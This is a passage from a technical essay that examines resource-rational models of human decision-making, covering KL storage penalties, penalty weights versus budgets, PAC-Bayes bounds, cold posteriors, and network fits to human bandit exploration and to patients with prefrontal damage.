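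One proposed repair is to cut the prior off at a smallest and a largest size, which makes its total finite. Hron and colleagues show that the answers then depend on the cut-offs. For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ predicts "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and observes a single "yes". The posterior mean of θ is 1.9 if the prior allows sizes from 0.1 to 10, 10.7 for 0.01 to 100, and 72 for 0.001 to 1,000. If the range is widened in other ways, the mean can approach zero or any positive number.

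The cut-offs also affect the bit count. For a q with the same cut-offs, widening the range of sizes from that of 32-bit numbers to that of 64-bit numbers adds about 2.1 nats per parameter, or roughly 100,000 nats for the recurrent connections in Binz and Schulz's network. The KL divergence grows without limit as the range widens, which is why *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) describes it as infinite. That paper replaces the log-uniform prior with a two-level prior, in which each parameter's distribution depends on a further quantity that has its own prior. This makes the KL divergence finite and computable, and the paper reports better network compression than with the original method. The horseshoe of 2019 is also a proper distribution, so the earliest of these models did not have the problem.

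Hron and colleagues suggest treating the objective as penalised maximum likelihood, in which the model maximises its fit to the data minus a penalty that rises with the ratio of each parameter's mean to its noise. On this reading, a modeller can multiply the penalty by any positive number, as β does. This is compatible with the resource-rational models, which require the penalty to track storage but don't require q to be a posterior. The penalty does track storage in comparisons between networks of the same design, because any finite prior range wide enough to contain both networks' parameters gives nearly the same difference in description length.

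### Few parameters or a simple function

Binz and colleagues describe their strongly limited networks as simple both in description length and in the number of parameters left. Neither guarantees a simple relationship between input and output. For example, if a learner keeps one parameter per cue, their heuristic of relying on the best cue corresponds to (1, 0, 0, 0), and their heuristic of counting all the cues equally corresponds to (1, 1, 1, 1). Both rules take only a few words to state, but the first has one non-zero parameter and the second has four.

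The KL penalty for each rule depends on the prior. In this table, each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.1, except that zeros are exact under the spike-and-slab prior. Under the prior in the last row, all four parameters are copies of a single number drawn from a standard normal.

| Prior over the four cue parameters | Equal weighting (nats) | Single cue (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent standard normals | 9.23 | 7.73 |
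| Spike-and-slab, 99% at zero | 27.65 | 6.94 |
| One shared value | 2.31 | infinite |

In the 2022 papers, the KL penalty applies to the parameters of the networks' learning procedure, not to these four numbers, so the table doesn't predict how those networks behave. They learn both heuristics when trained on suitable families of tasks. But the table does show that a sparse prior doesn't inherently favour rules that treat everything alike, even though such rules are easy to describe.

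Counting non-zero parameters can also make a flexible rule look simple. For example, a rule that answers "yes" whenever sin(kx) is positive has only one parameter, k, so it would count as being as simple as possible. Yet if the values of x are suitably spaced, you can reproduce any pattern of yes and no answers by choosing the right k. The KL penalty does better here, because k needs many digits, and each extra digit adds 2.3 nats to the penalty under the log-uniform prior.

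### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and it doesn't depend on choosing a prior over parameters. Binz uses it to define the simplicity of a learning algorithm. The program must be written in a universal language, one that can express any computation. Switching to another universal language changes the length by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is the same for every object.

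No program can compute this quantity for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That string would then have a short program, which is a contradiction. People can only find upper limits, by exhibiting a program that produces the object.

Binz and colleagues say that their model relaxes the requirement for a universal language and could be viewed as "a practical implementation of Kolmogorov complexity". The comparison holds in that a trained network's KL divergence is also an upper limit, since a better q might exist. But Kolmogorov complexity is nearly independent of the language because of the guarantee about translators, which no longer holds without universality. The KL divergence for the same solution can differ between two priors by any amount, even infinitely, as in the last row of the table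 above. The log-uniform prior also leaves one constant undetermined for every parameter in the network, while Kolmogorov complexity has only one for each pair of languages. The KL divergence is closer to the length of a program in a small special-purpose language that the modeller designed.

### Limit or prior

If the prior matters this much, a heuristic that comes out of a resource-limited model may owe more to the prior than to the limit. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that heuristics work because they embody priors that match the environment, an explanation that doesn't depend on saving resources. Binz and colleagues summarise their work as showing that heuristics emerge from Bayesian inference as the prior becomes infinitely strong. Parpart and colleagues found a prior that produces equal weighting, but relying on one cue was harder to derive and required an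 extra decision rule.

A small case shows how hard it can be to tell the two accounts apart. Suppose the data alone put a parameter at 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the prior is a standard normal. Ordinary Bayesian inference, with β = 1, gives a mean of 1.6. There are two ways to bring the mean down to 1:

| Change | Mean of q | Standard deviation of q |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limit: β = 4, prior standard deviation 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
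| Stronger prior: β = 1, prior standard deviation 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both learners have the same average estimate, but the one with the tighter limit is less certain of it, so its choices should be noisier or less confident. An experiment could in principle detect this, but Binz and Schulz also fit a rate of random choices for each participant, which could account for part of the difference.

As a control, Binz and colleagues train networks with β = 0 on the same tasks. These networks show only an initial tendency towards heuristics, which shows that adapting to the environment is not enough by itself. But setting β = 0 removes the whole KL term, including the prior, so the comparison shows the combined effect of the limit and the prior but not how much each contributes. Separating them would require training penalised networks with several priors, including one that doesn't favour zeros,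 and every penalised network in the paper uses the log-uniform prior. The closest thing to such a test is a pair of exploration studies, one by Binz and Endres with the horseshoe prior and one by Binz and Schulz with the log-uniform prior. Both found more sophisticated exploration as the limit loosened, but both priors favour zeros, and the training algorithm also differed between the studies.

### Priors learned from experience

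A modeller could let experience set the prior instead of choosing it. Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors*, did this for an agent's actions. Their agent draws an action from its prior and improves it by trial and error for a limited number of steps. A neural network then learns to imitate the chosen actions and becomes the prior for the next decision, so later searches start from better guesses. When the agent has one prior for all situations, the best one is its average behaviour across them. This corresponds to the average q, the prior that makes the KL penalty equal to mutual information.

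The toy problem used to test the method has six situations, each with one best action between 0 and 1. An agent could also keep several priors and use part of its search to choose among them. This helped more when the agent had more steps in total.

The same idea, applied to parameters, would change what "simple" means. The one-cue learner's q of (0.9, 0.1) had a KL penalty of 0.368 nats under an even prior, but the penalty would be zero if experience had moved the prior to (0.9, 0.1). Familiar strategies would have small penalties, so someone who has spent years giving cues equal weight might find that easier than relying on one. This is psychologically plausible, but a modeller who fits the prior to people's choices could make almost any strategy look simple. An independent record of the tasks people had met would limit the modeller's freedom to do this.

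The learned prior also takes up storage. Leaving it out of the count did little harm in Hinton and van Camp's network because the fitted prior was so small. A prior that is itself a neural network could hold more information than the solutions that have a low KL penalty under it, and the penalty would not include any of that information.

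## How the penalty weight trades fit against storage

A modeller can limit storage with a penalty of weight β, as Binz and Endres did, or with a storage budget C, as Binz and Schulz did. If q can be any distribution, the two methods give the same set of solutions, but for neural networks the solutions can differ. The methods also predict different behaviour when the stakes rise or the amount of data grows.

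### The price of one more nat

Suppose q minimises L + βK, where L is its expected loss and K is its KL divergence. No other distribution can have a lower loss with no more KL, because its total would then be lower. So q also has the lowest loss possible under the budget C = K. The penalty weight β is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint KL ≤ C, which is the rate at which the lowest achievable loss falls as the budget grows.

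Raising β never raises the KL divergence of the solution and never improves its fit. To prove this, take two penalty weights, β₁ < β₂, whose solutions have losses L₁ and L₂ and KL divergences K₁ and K₂. Each solution does at least as well as the other at its own penalty weight:

L₁ + β₁K₁ ≤ L₂ + β₁K₂

L₂ + β₂K₂ ≤ L₁ + β₂K₁

Together these give

β₁(K₁ − K₂) ≤ L₂ − L₁ ≤ β₂(K₁ − K₂)

The left side is at most the right side and β₁ < β₂, so K₁ ≥ K₂. The left side is therefore at least zero, so L₂ ≥ L₁. The last line also shows that the loss added per nat saved lies between β₁ and β₂.

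The proof assumes nothing about the loss or the family of distributions, so it applies to neural networks too, as long as training finds the best q at each β. This gives modellers a simple check on training. If a network's KL rises when β rises, the optimiser has missed the best solution in at least one of the runs.

### The solution and a worked example

When q can be any distribution, the solution has a formula. Collecting the logarithms in the objective gives

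E_q [ −ln p(data|θ) ] + β · KL(q‖p) = β · KL(q‖q*) − β ln Z

q*(θ) = p(θ) · p(data|θ)^(1/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes q* sum to one. Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero when q = q*, so q* is the solution. At β = 1 the formula is Bayes' theorem. A larger β flattens the likelihood by raising it to a power below one, and as β grows without limit, q* returns to the prior. As β shrinks towards zero, q* concentrates on the parameter values that fit best. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, derive a solution of the same form for an agent that pays the KL penalty on its actions, a problem closely related to rate-distortion theory in engineering.

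For example, suppose a learner estimates a number θ from ten measurements that average 1. Its prior for θ is a standard normal, and the measurement noise has a variance of 1. Then q* is a normal distribution with mean (10/β)/(1 + 10/β) and variance 1/(1 + 10/β). The excess loss in the table is the expected loss minus the loss of the best-fitting value, θ = 1. For a q with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals 5 × [(1 − m)² + s²].

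| Penalty weight β | Mean of q | Standard deviation of q | KL (nats) | Expected excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 3.75 |
| No storage (q = p) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The first 0.22 nats reduce the loss by 6.25, or about 28 per nat. Going from β = 10 to β = 1 takes another 0.94 nats and reduces the loss by 3.25, about 3.5 per nat. The step to β = 0.1 takes 1.15 nats and reduces it by 0.45, about 0.4 per nat. Each rate lies between the penalty weights at the two ends of its step, as the proof requires. A learner with very little storage can therefore get most of the available fit.

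### Budgets that no price can reach

If q can be any distribution, every KL budget that limits the learner corresponds to some penalty weight. Suppose a learner tosses a coin to decide whether to draw its parameters from q₁ or q₂. Its expected loss is the average of the two losses, and its KL divergence is at most the average of the two KLs. The curve of lowest achievable loss against KL therefore never rises above a straight line between two of its points. At every point on such a curve, a straight line touches it from below, and the steepness of that line is the penalty weight that leads to that point.

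The networks in these models give each parameter its own independent distribution, such as a normal distribution. Choosing between two of these joint distributions by coin toss usually produces a distribution outside the family, so the curve of fit against storage can have bulges.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training can produce only three networks for the four-cue problem:

| Network | Expected loss | KL (nats) |
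|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cues | 100 | 0 |
| Uses the best cue | 70 | 40 |
| Uses all four cues | 20 | 60 |

With a budget of 50 nats, the best-cue network is the right choice, but no penalty weight β selects it. For β below 1.33, the four-cue network has the lowest total, and above 1.33 the network that ignores the cues does. A modeller who fitted β to someone relying on the best cue would therefore find no value that matched, even though that person was making the best use of 50 nats. A learner that could choose between networks at random would do better than the best-cue network by using the four-cue network in two games out of three and ignoring the cues in the third. Its loss would average 46.7, and it would use at most 40 nats.

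Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a purely mathematical example. They minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The best x is arcsin ε, which lies inside the range. The penalised version, cos x + c·sin x, always has its minimum at one of the ends. The minimum is at π/2, where sin x exceeds ε, if c is below 1, and at 0, where sin x is zero, if c is above 1.

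Ramirez and colleagues also report how many training runs it takes to find the right penalty weight. When they wanted a network with half of its parameters at zero, a search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that target. A method that imposes the limit directly can do this in one run. A penalty weight that works well for one task may also be useless for another, because it depends on the scale of the loss, whereas a budget is in nats for every task.

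### Letting training find the price

Binz and Schulz set the budget and let training adjust β, a method known as dual gradient ascent. After each batch of simulated games, the algorithm makes two changes:

1. It moves q a small step in the direction that lowers L + β · KL(q‖p).
2. It changes β to β + α · (KL(q‖p) − C), where α is a small step size.

If the network stores more than the budget C allows, β rises and pushes the KL divergence down. If the network is under budget, β falls and the network can store more to improve its fit. When the budget is tight enough to limit what the network stores, β stops changing only once the KL divergence equals C. The Lagrangian is L + β · (KL − C), and training adjusts q to lower it and β to raise it.

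Binz and Schulz ran this for a million batches of 32 games per network and confirmed that the final description lengths matched their targets. The match doesn't show that the networks performed as well as they could have at those lengths.

The basic version can also fail to converge when the problem has bulges like those above. On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tried, but only after they changed the update so that β also responded strongly to the current size of the violation.

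A fixed penalty weight and a fixed storage limit are also different psychological hypotheses. Suppose the loss measures money and an experimenter multiplies every pay-off by ten. For a learner with a fixed β, the tenfold larger loss has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the learner should store more. In the table above, storage would rise from 0.22 nats to 1.16. A learner with a fixed storage limit should store the same amount as before. If people choose in more sophisticated ways when more money is at stake, then at least part of what limits them behaves like a penalty weight, as one would expect if storing something takes effort.

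### Tight memory or little experience

The formula for q* can also be interpreted without reference to storage. The learner updates its beliefs as if it had seen N/β data points, because the likelihood is a product over the N data points and raising it to the power 1/β makes each one count as 1/β of a data point. In the table, the learner with β = 10 and ten measurements averaging 1 has the same q as an ordinary Bayesian with a single measurement of 1.

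In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, data arrive as a stream and the modeller doesn't know the dataset size N in advance. Binz and Endres therefore trained networks for assumed dataset sizes N/β of 256, 512 and so on up to 8,192. A network with a small assumed dataset size can represent a person with little memory or a person who has rarely met problems of this kind. Binz and Endres suggested that some participants might do better because of more experience with related problems, and wanted methods that could separate the effects of experience and memory.

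Experience here means the games a person has met before the experiment. The rounds within a laboratory game are the input to the learning procedure and don't count towards N. An experimenter therefore can't read N off the task, but several kinds of data could help:

- **Long practice.** An inexperienced learner should keep improving as N grows. So should one who pays a fixed price. With β = 10 and a thousand measurements averaging 1, the learner in the table would reach a mean of 0.99 and a KL of 2.30 nats. A learner with a budget of 0.22 nats would stay at a mean of 0.5, however many measurements it made. A plateau therefore suggests a budget, but continued improvement doesn't distinguish a price from inexperience.
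- **Differences between people.** Suppose the true value is 1 and many learners each make their own measurements. Learners with β = 10 and ten measurements give estimates that average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.16. Ordinary Bayesians with one measurement also average 0.5, but their standard deviation is 0.5. People with little experience should differ more from each other, because each of them has seen a small and different sample.
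- **Other tasks.** Someone with little storage should use simple strategies even for familiar kinds of problem, if the better strategies take many nats to describe. Someone with little experience should do so only for unfamiliar ones.
- **Changes to memory alone.** Binz and Schulz compared networks with small budgets to patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. The patients did not lose their past when they were injured, so lack of experience is a less natural explanation for their choices, although an injury can affect much more than storage. The same paper's comparison with adolescents can't separate the explanations, because older participants have both more mature brains and more experience.

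Binz and Endres also proposed relating β to how long people take to decide. That would tell us about a limit on computation, which the KL penalty doesn't measure.

### A bound on errors with new data

In learning theory, the KL penalty also limits how far a learner can overfit. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") is a guarantee about how much worse a learner will do on new examples than on its training examples. A parameter value drawn from the prior can't have overfitted, because the prior was fixed before the data arrived. The further training moves q from the prior, the more chance it has had to fit noise.

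Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved the form that most later work uses. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, the n examples are independent, and p does not depend on them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every q at once:

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [ KL(q‖p) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

Both errors are averages over parameters drawn from q, and kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with those probabilities. Because the bound holds for every q at once, the learner may choose q after seeing the data. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) notes that an older and looser bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)²:

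true error − training error ≤ √( [ KL(q‖p) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / 2n )

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.1, and the two forms give these guarantees:

| KL(q‖p) in nats | Largest gap between the errors (looser form) | Largest true error if the training error is zero (Maurer's form) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| 500 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.095 |

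With the looser form, the true error rate of a network that needs 50 nats is at most 2.4 percentage points above its training error, compared with 22 points for a network that needs 5,000.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) compares this with Bayesian inference, where the penalty is the KL divergence itself and not its square root. Under a square root, each extra nat adds less to the penalty as the total rises. With 50,000 examples and the looser bound, the 51st nat is worthwhile only if it removes about ten training errors. After 5,000 nats, about one error is enough. The trade-off also depends on the loss. According to *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016), minimising PAC-Bayes bounds for a negative log-likelihood loss also maximises the total probability that the model gives the data, which is the Bayesian criterion and corresponds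 to β = 1.

These guarantees are often too loose to be useful for large networks. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained nontrivial bounds for neural networks, but that a held-out test set still estimates the true error much better. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many standard PAC-Bayes bounds guarantee nothing when applied to the parameters of large language models.

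Binz and Schulz mention that a PAC-Bayes bound for unseen tasks could also motivate their objective, and they consider this compatible with the storage interpretation. But the theorem requires a prior whose probabilities sum to one, and their log-uniform prior has an infinite total. Even with a proper prior, the bound wouldn't explain why the networks need small budgets. The networks were trained on 32 million simulated games. With that many games, the looser bound limits the gap to about 0.013 at 10,000 nats, where the loss in a game runs from 0 to 1. A designer who cared only about performance in new games of the same kind would have no reason to reduce the budget to 100 nats. A person who has met only a few hundred such games would have a reason, but this is again the explanation based on experience.

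### Is β = 1 special?

In Bayesian theory, no penalty weight makes better predictions on average than β = 1, provided the model of the data and the prior are right and q can match the posterior. In practice, people who train Bayesian neural networks often choose smaller values. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) listed earlier studies that used weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and knew of no published network that performed well at β = 1.

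Their own experiments used a temperature T, which raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T. The penalty weight β affects only the likelihood. In the ten-measurement example, T = 0.1 keeps the mean of q at 0.91 and reduces its standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.095, while β = 0.1 moves the mean to 0.99. With a normal prior, using a temperature of T is equivalent to setting β = T and multiplying the prior variance by T.

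Wenzel and colleagues sampled parameters from the posterior of a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and averaged the samples' predictions. At temperature T = 1, this average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved it, and even T = 0.0001 was better than T = 1. For a network that judged film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. When they instead generated the data from the model and its prior, T = 1 was best, which suggested that the real tasks violated an assumption of the Bayesian setting.

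Researchers have since found several possible causes of the cold posterior effect. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors imply far too much noise in the labels. People have checked the labels in sets such as CIFAR-10 carefully, so each label should count for more than it does in the model, and lowering the temperature gives it more weight. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes most of the effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, and finds that networks can perform nearly as well as possible without a cold posterior. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because later work still found the effect after treating the copies in a properly Bayesian way.

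*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect can appear even when the model and prior are correct and the data are unaltered. The effect comes from using an independent normal distribution for each parameter, a common choice in resource-rational models.

Suppose a model has P cues that always move together, so the data carry information about only one combination of its P parameters. Suppose also that the exact posterior reduces the variance of a prediction from 1 to 1/101, or about 0.01. Independent distributions over the parameters can't represent knowledge about a combination, so each parameter gets only 1/P of the information. The variance of the prediction is then 1/(1 + 100/P), which is 0.02 with two parameters. With 1,024 parameters it is 0.91, almost as high as without any data. A temperature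 of about 0.011 would restore the right variance in the larger model.

Odgers and colleagues prove that, in linear regression with a prior of equal width in every direction, independent normals never underestimate the average variance of predictions for inputs like those in training. They often underestimate the variance for unfamiliar inputs, and a temperature above 1 can then work better.

The newest comparison supports the view that the approximation matters more than the shape of the prior. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested seven approximation methods with four kinds of prior on three image datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001 and without data augmentation. Changing the kind of prior made little difference. Methods that give each parameter its own normal distribution showed a strong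 cold posterior effect, while methods that train several networks and push them apart were much less sensitive to temperature. The priors had fixed settings and differed mainly in the probability they gave to large values, so the experiment provides little evidence about the sparse priors in the models of Binz and colleagues.

Similar results exist for reinforcement learning. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that networks combining Bayesian methods with Q-learning scored better at lower temperatures in four small video games. Binz and Endres also used Q-learning in 2019.

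A β below 1 can therefore make up for a poor approximation or for a model that expects too much noise, so it may not mean that a learner has plenty of storage. The meaning of β = 1 also depends on how the modeller writes the loss. Binz and Endres assume normal errors with a fixed standard deviation σ, which makes the loss a squared error divided by 2σ². Doubling σ² halves the loss and has the same effect on q as doubling β. Since q depends only on the product βσ², β = 1 has a Bayesian meaning only if σ is right. The objective of Binz and Schulz contains rewards in place of a log-likelihood, so β = 1 has no special meaning there.

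### When the model is wrong

When a model is wrong, the penalty weight may also need to be above 1. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* with a regression problem. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they chose x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The best prediction of y is always zero, and the learner could choose this or curves of up to fifty terms. But its model wrongly assumed that the noise was the same everywhere.

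The noiseless points caused severe overfitting even though they lie exactly on the correct line. With 100 data points, the Bayesian prediction followed a wiggly curve far from zero. In the main experiments, more data made the results worse for a while, because the posterior moved to increasingly complicated models. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the noiseless points, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

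Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power that they call the learning rate, which is 1/β here. They choose it with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate value, SafeBayes goes through the data in order, forms q from the points so far, and records the average loss on the next point for parameters drawn from q. It then chooses the candidate with the smallest total loss. In the example with fifty terms, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4 (β ≈ 2.5), and the overfitting disappeared.

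The result depends on how one scores predictions. The ordinary posterior did well on log-likelihood, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that someone who cares only about that score should keep β = 1. But it did poorly on squared error and gave poor estimates of how large its errors would be. The two also caution that it is not clear how often real data behave like this.

β often affects predictions less than this example suggests. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that for moderate and large samples, predictions are almost the same for any β within a fixed range, even if the model is wrong. With small samples, β does affect predictions. The proof also requires the posterior to concentrate around one answer as data accumulate. Grünwald and van Ommen's posterior does not concentrate at the sample sizes where it overfits, and McLatchie and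 colleagues note that neural networks never meet the requirement.

Choosing β from the data is also hard. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated a regression with three cues and fitted a model that omitted one of them. As the sample size n grew from 100 to 5,000, SafeBayes gave a roughly constant β. A common alternative, which tests how much probability the learner gives to each held-out data point, gave values of β that grew roughly in proportion to n. The assumed dataset size n/β stays about the same under this method, so the learner behaves as if it never gets more than a fixed amount of data.

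A person can have good reasons to behave like this. Suppose ten friends recommend film B, and all ten have read the same review. A model that treats them as independent sources counts one opinion ten times, and β = 10 corrects the mistake exactly. An observer who didn't know about the review might attribute how little the person learned to limited memory. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same number of recommendations from sources they know to be independent. Someone who was discounting repeated evidence should learn more from each one, while a memory limit gives no reason to expect a change.

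## Storage limits and human exploration

Binz and Endres first looked for signs of limited storage in a task called the two-armed bandit. The player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine they chose. Taking the machine that looks better earns points now, while trying the other may reveal that it pays more, which helps only if there are rounds left to use that information.

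The best strategy would take into account every way the game could continue. Even if each machine could only win or lose, a ten-round game would have about a million possible histories, and real payouts can take many more values. Exact solutions exist only for a few special cases, and Binz and Schulz note that people depart substantially from the optimum even in the simplest bandit problems. Psychologists therefore describe people's choices with simpler strategies.

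### Three exploration strategies

Both studies reanalyse an experiment that Samuel Gershman published in 2018, in which 44 people each played 20 games of ten rounds. Each machine's average payout was random, typically within about 10 points of zero, and single payouts varied around that average with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Suppose a player has tried machine A four times, for an average of 5 points, and machine B once, for 3 points. By Bayes' theorem, the best estimate is 4.9 for A, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and 2.7 for B, with a standard deviation of 3.0.

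Value-based random choice, also called Boltzmann or softmax exploration, uses only the difference between the two machines' estimated values. The player usually picks the machine with the higher estimate, and picks the other one more often when the difference is small.

In Thompson sampling, the player draws one plausible average for each machine from that machine's distribution and picks the machine with the higher draw. The chance of picking A is therefore the probability that A is better, given the evidence so far.

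The upper confidence bound (UCB) strategy adds a bonus to each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty. With a bonus of two standard deviations, A scores 8.0 and B scores 8.8, so the player picks B. Researchers call this directed exploration, because the player seeks out the less familiar option. Value-based random choice and Thompson sampling are forms of random exploration.

The strategies separate when the player's uncertainty changes but the estimates don't:

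| Strategy | Chance of choosing A now | Chance if both standard deviations halve |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based random choice (set to match Thompson sampling now) | 74% | 74% |
| Thompson sampling | 74% | 90% |
| UCB, bonus of two standard deviations | 0% | 100% |

Gershman combined all three in one regression:

P(choose A) = Φ( w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU )

Here V is the difference between the estimates, RU is the difference between their standard deviations, and TU is the total uncertainty, the square root of the sum of the two variances. Φ converts any number into a probability. A large w₁ indicates value-based choice, a large w₂ an uncertainty bonus, and a large w₃ Thompson sampling. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* describes the equation as the simplest exact hybrid of UCB and Thompson sampling. Fitting it to the choices of a person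 or a neural network measures how much they rely on each strategy.

### The network as a learning algorithm

Binz and his co-authors did not program any of these strategies into their networks. They trained recurrent networks to earn points in simulated games:

1. The simulator creates a new pair of machines, and the network draws its parameters from q.
2. In each round, the network receives its last choice and payout and updates its running memory, which in the 2022 network is a list of 128 numbers.
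3. From the running memory, the network computes its next choice. The 2019 networks estimate the value of each machine and take the higher one, while the 2022 networks produce a probability for each machine.
4. After the game, training adjusts q to earn more points while limiting the KL divergence from the prior. The running memory starts afresh in the next game.

The same parameters are used for every pair of machines, so they can store only the procedure for turning past payouts into the next choice. The KL limit restricts how complex that procedure can be. It does not affect memory within a game, so a network limited to 10 nats has the same 128 numbers of running memory as one limited to 10,000.

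Binz and Schulz expected networks with small budgets to compute little more than average payouts, or noisy versions of them. Networks with more storage could also track how uncertain each average is, which both Thompson sampling and UCB require.

### Comparison with the bandit players

Binz and Endres's networks earned more as the assumed dataset size rose from 256 to 8,192, which loosened the storage limit. When the limit was tightest, the networks' regression coefficients were mostly value-based. As it loosened, the coefficients moved gradually towards those of a network with no KL penalty.

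The people also varied. A large fraction looked like Thompson samplers, and others used a mixture of strategies. For 42 of the 44, Bayes factors strongly favored the networks over a rule that always takes the machine with the higher estimate. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the same choices. To account for the networks' six settings, Binz and Endres averaged the probability over all six for each person.

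Across all participants and 8,800 choices, twice the logarithm of the Bayes factor was 72.8 for the networks over Thompson sampling and 5,391.4 for the networks over UCB. Per choice, the networks gave what people did a probability about 0.4% higher than Thompson sampling did, and about 36% higher than UCB did. The evidence against UCB as a description of everyone is therefore overwhelming, but the networks were only slightly better than plain Thompson sampling. They also had an advantage, because their settings could vary between people while Thompson sampling was the same for everyone.

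Nine people were closest to the networks at a setting of 512, nine at 1,024, twenty at 4,096 and six at 8,192, but nobody at 2,048. Binz and Endres do not explain this gap. If storage varied smoothly between people, someone should have been closest to the networks at 2,048. People may fall into distinct groups, or the ten networks trained at 2,048 may have turned out slightly worse than those at neighbouring settings.

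In the 2022 study, with its storage budgets, the regression gave a clearer sequence of strategies:

| Storage budget (nats) | Strategy of the trained networks |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Value-based random choice, very noisy |
| 100 to 1,000 | Growing reliance on Thompson sampling, with some value-based choice |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Mostly Thompson sampling, with a small uncertainty bonus |

The positions of these boundaries are uncertain because the log-uniform prior doesn't fix the zero point of the scale, but their order doesn't depend on the zero point.

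Binz and Schulz then fitted two numbers for each person, a budget and a rate ε of choices made completely at random. They compared models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every fitted number to a measure of misfit, so lower is better. The limited networks scored 5,562.63, and Gershman's hybrid, which has three coefficients, scored 6,158.91. The limited networks best described 32 of the 44 people.

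The 596-point difference is less decisive than it looks. If the totals are sums over participants, 233 points come from the penalty for the hybrid's third coefficient. The rest reflects the networks' better fit, which is about 182 nats in total, or 4 nats per person. The networks assigned a typical probability of 0.75 to each choice people made, compared with 0.73 for the hybrid.

Much of that could come from the random-choice rate, which the networks had and the hybrid didn't. If a model gives a choice a probability of 0.001 and the person makes it anyway, perhaps by pressing the wrong key, the loss is 6.9 nats. With a 2% random-choice rate, the loss is only 4.5 nats. A few such slips per person would close much of the gap, so the hybrid should have had a random-choice rate too. BIC also counts the budget as one parameter, although choosing it meant picking the best match from many separately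 trained networks.

The comparison with an unlimited network is a better test of the limit itself. That network had the same design and the same allowance for random choices, but it fitted people's behavior worse than the limited networks did. So something about the limited networks resembles people, though it may not be the limit, because those networks also have a sparse prior and noise in their parameters.

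The two papers also describe Gershman's experiment differently. In the 2022 paper, the spread of the machines' averages is 10 and the spread of the payouts is 1. If these numbers are variances, the problem is the same but in different units. But the paper writes its other distributions with standard deviations, and if these numbers are standard deviations too, the game is much less noisy than the one people played.

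### Patients with prefrontal damage

An experimenter can't change how many nats a person has, so Binz and Schulz looked for groups whose resources might plausibly differ. One group was patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Antoine Bechara and colleagues had tested such patients in 1994 with the Iowa Gambling Task, a bandit with four decks of cards and 100 choices. The two high-risk decks give 100 points per card but carry penalties that average 125, for an average loss of 25. The two low-risk decks give 50 points per card with penalties that average 25, for an average gain of 25. Healthy people learn to prefer the low-risk decks, but the patients keep choosing the high-risk ones.

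The patients did worse than chance, which is hard for a model to reproduce because random choices would land on high-risk decks only half the time. Networks with small budgets chose these decks most of the time, as the patients did, while networks with large budgets mostly chose the low-risk decks. Binz and Schulz explain that the gains are easier to learn because they are the same on every card, while the penalties are irregular, so a network with little storage learns the gains but not the penalties.

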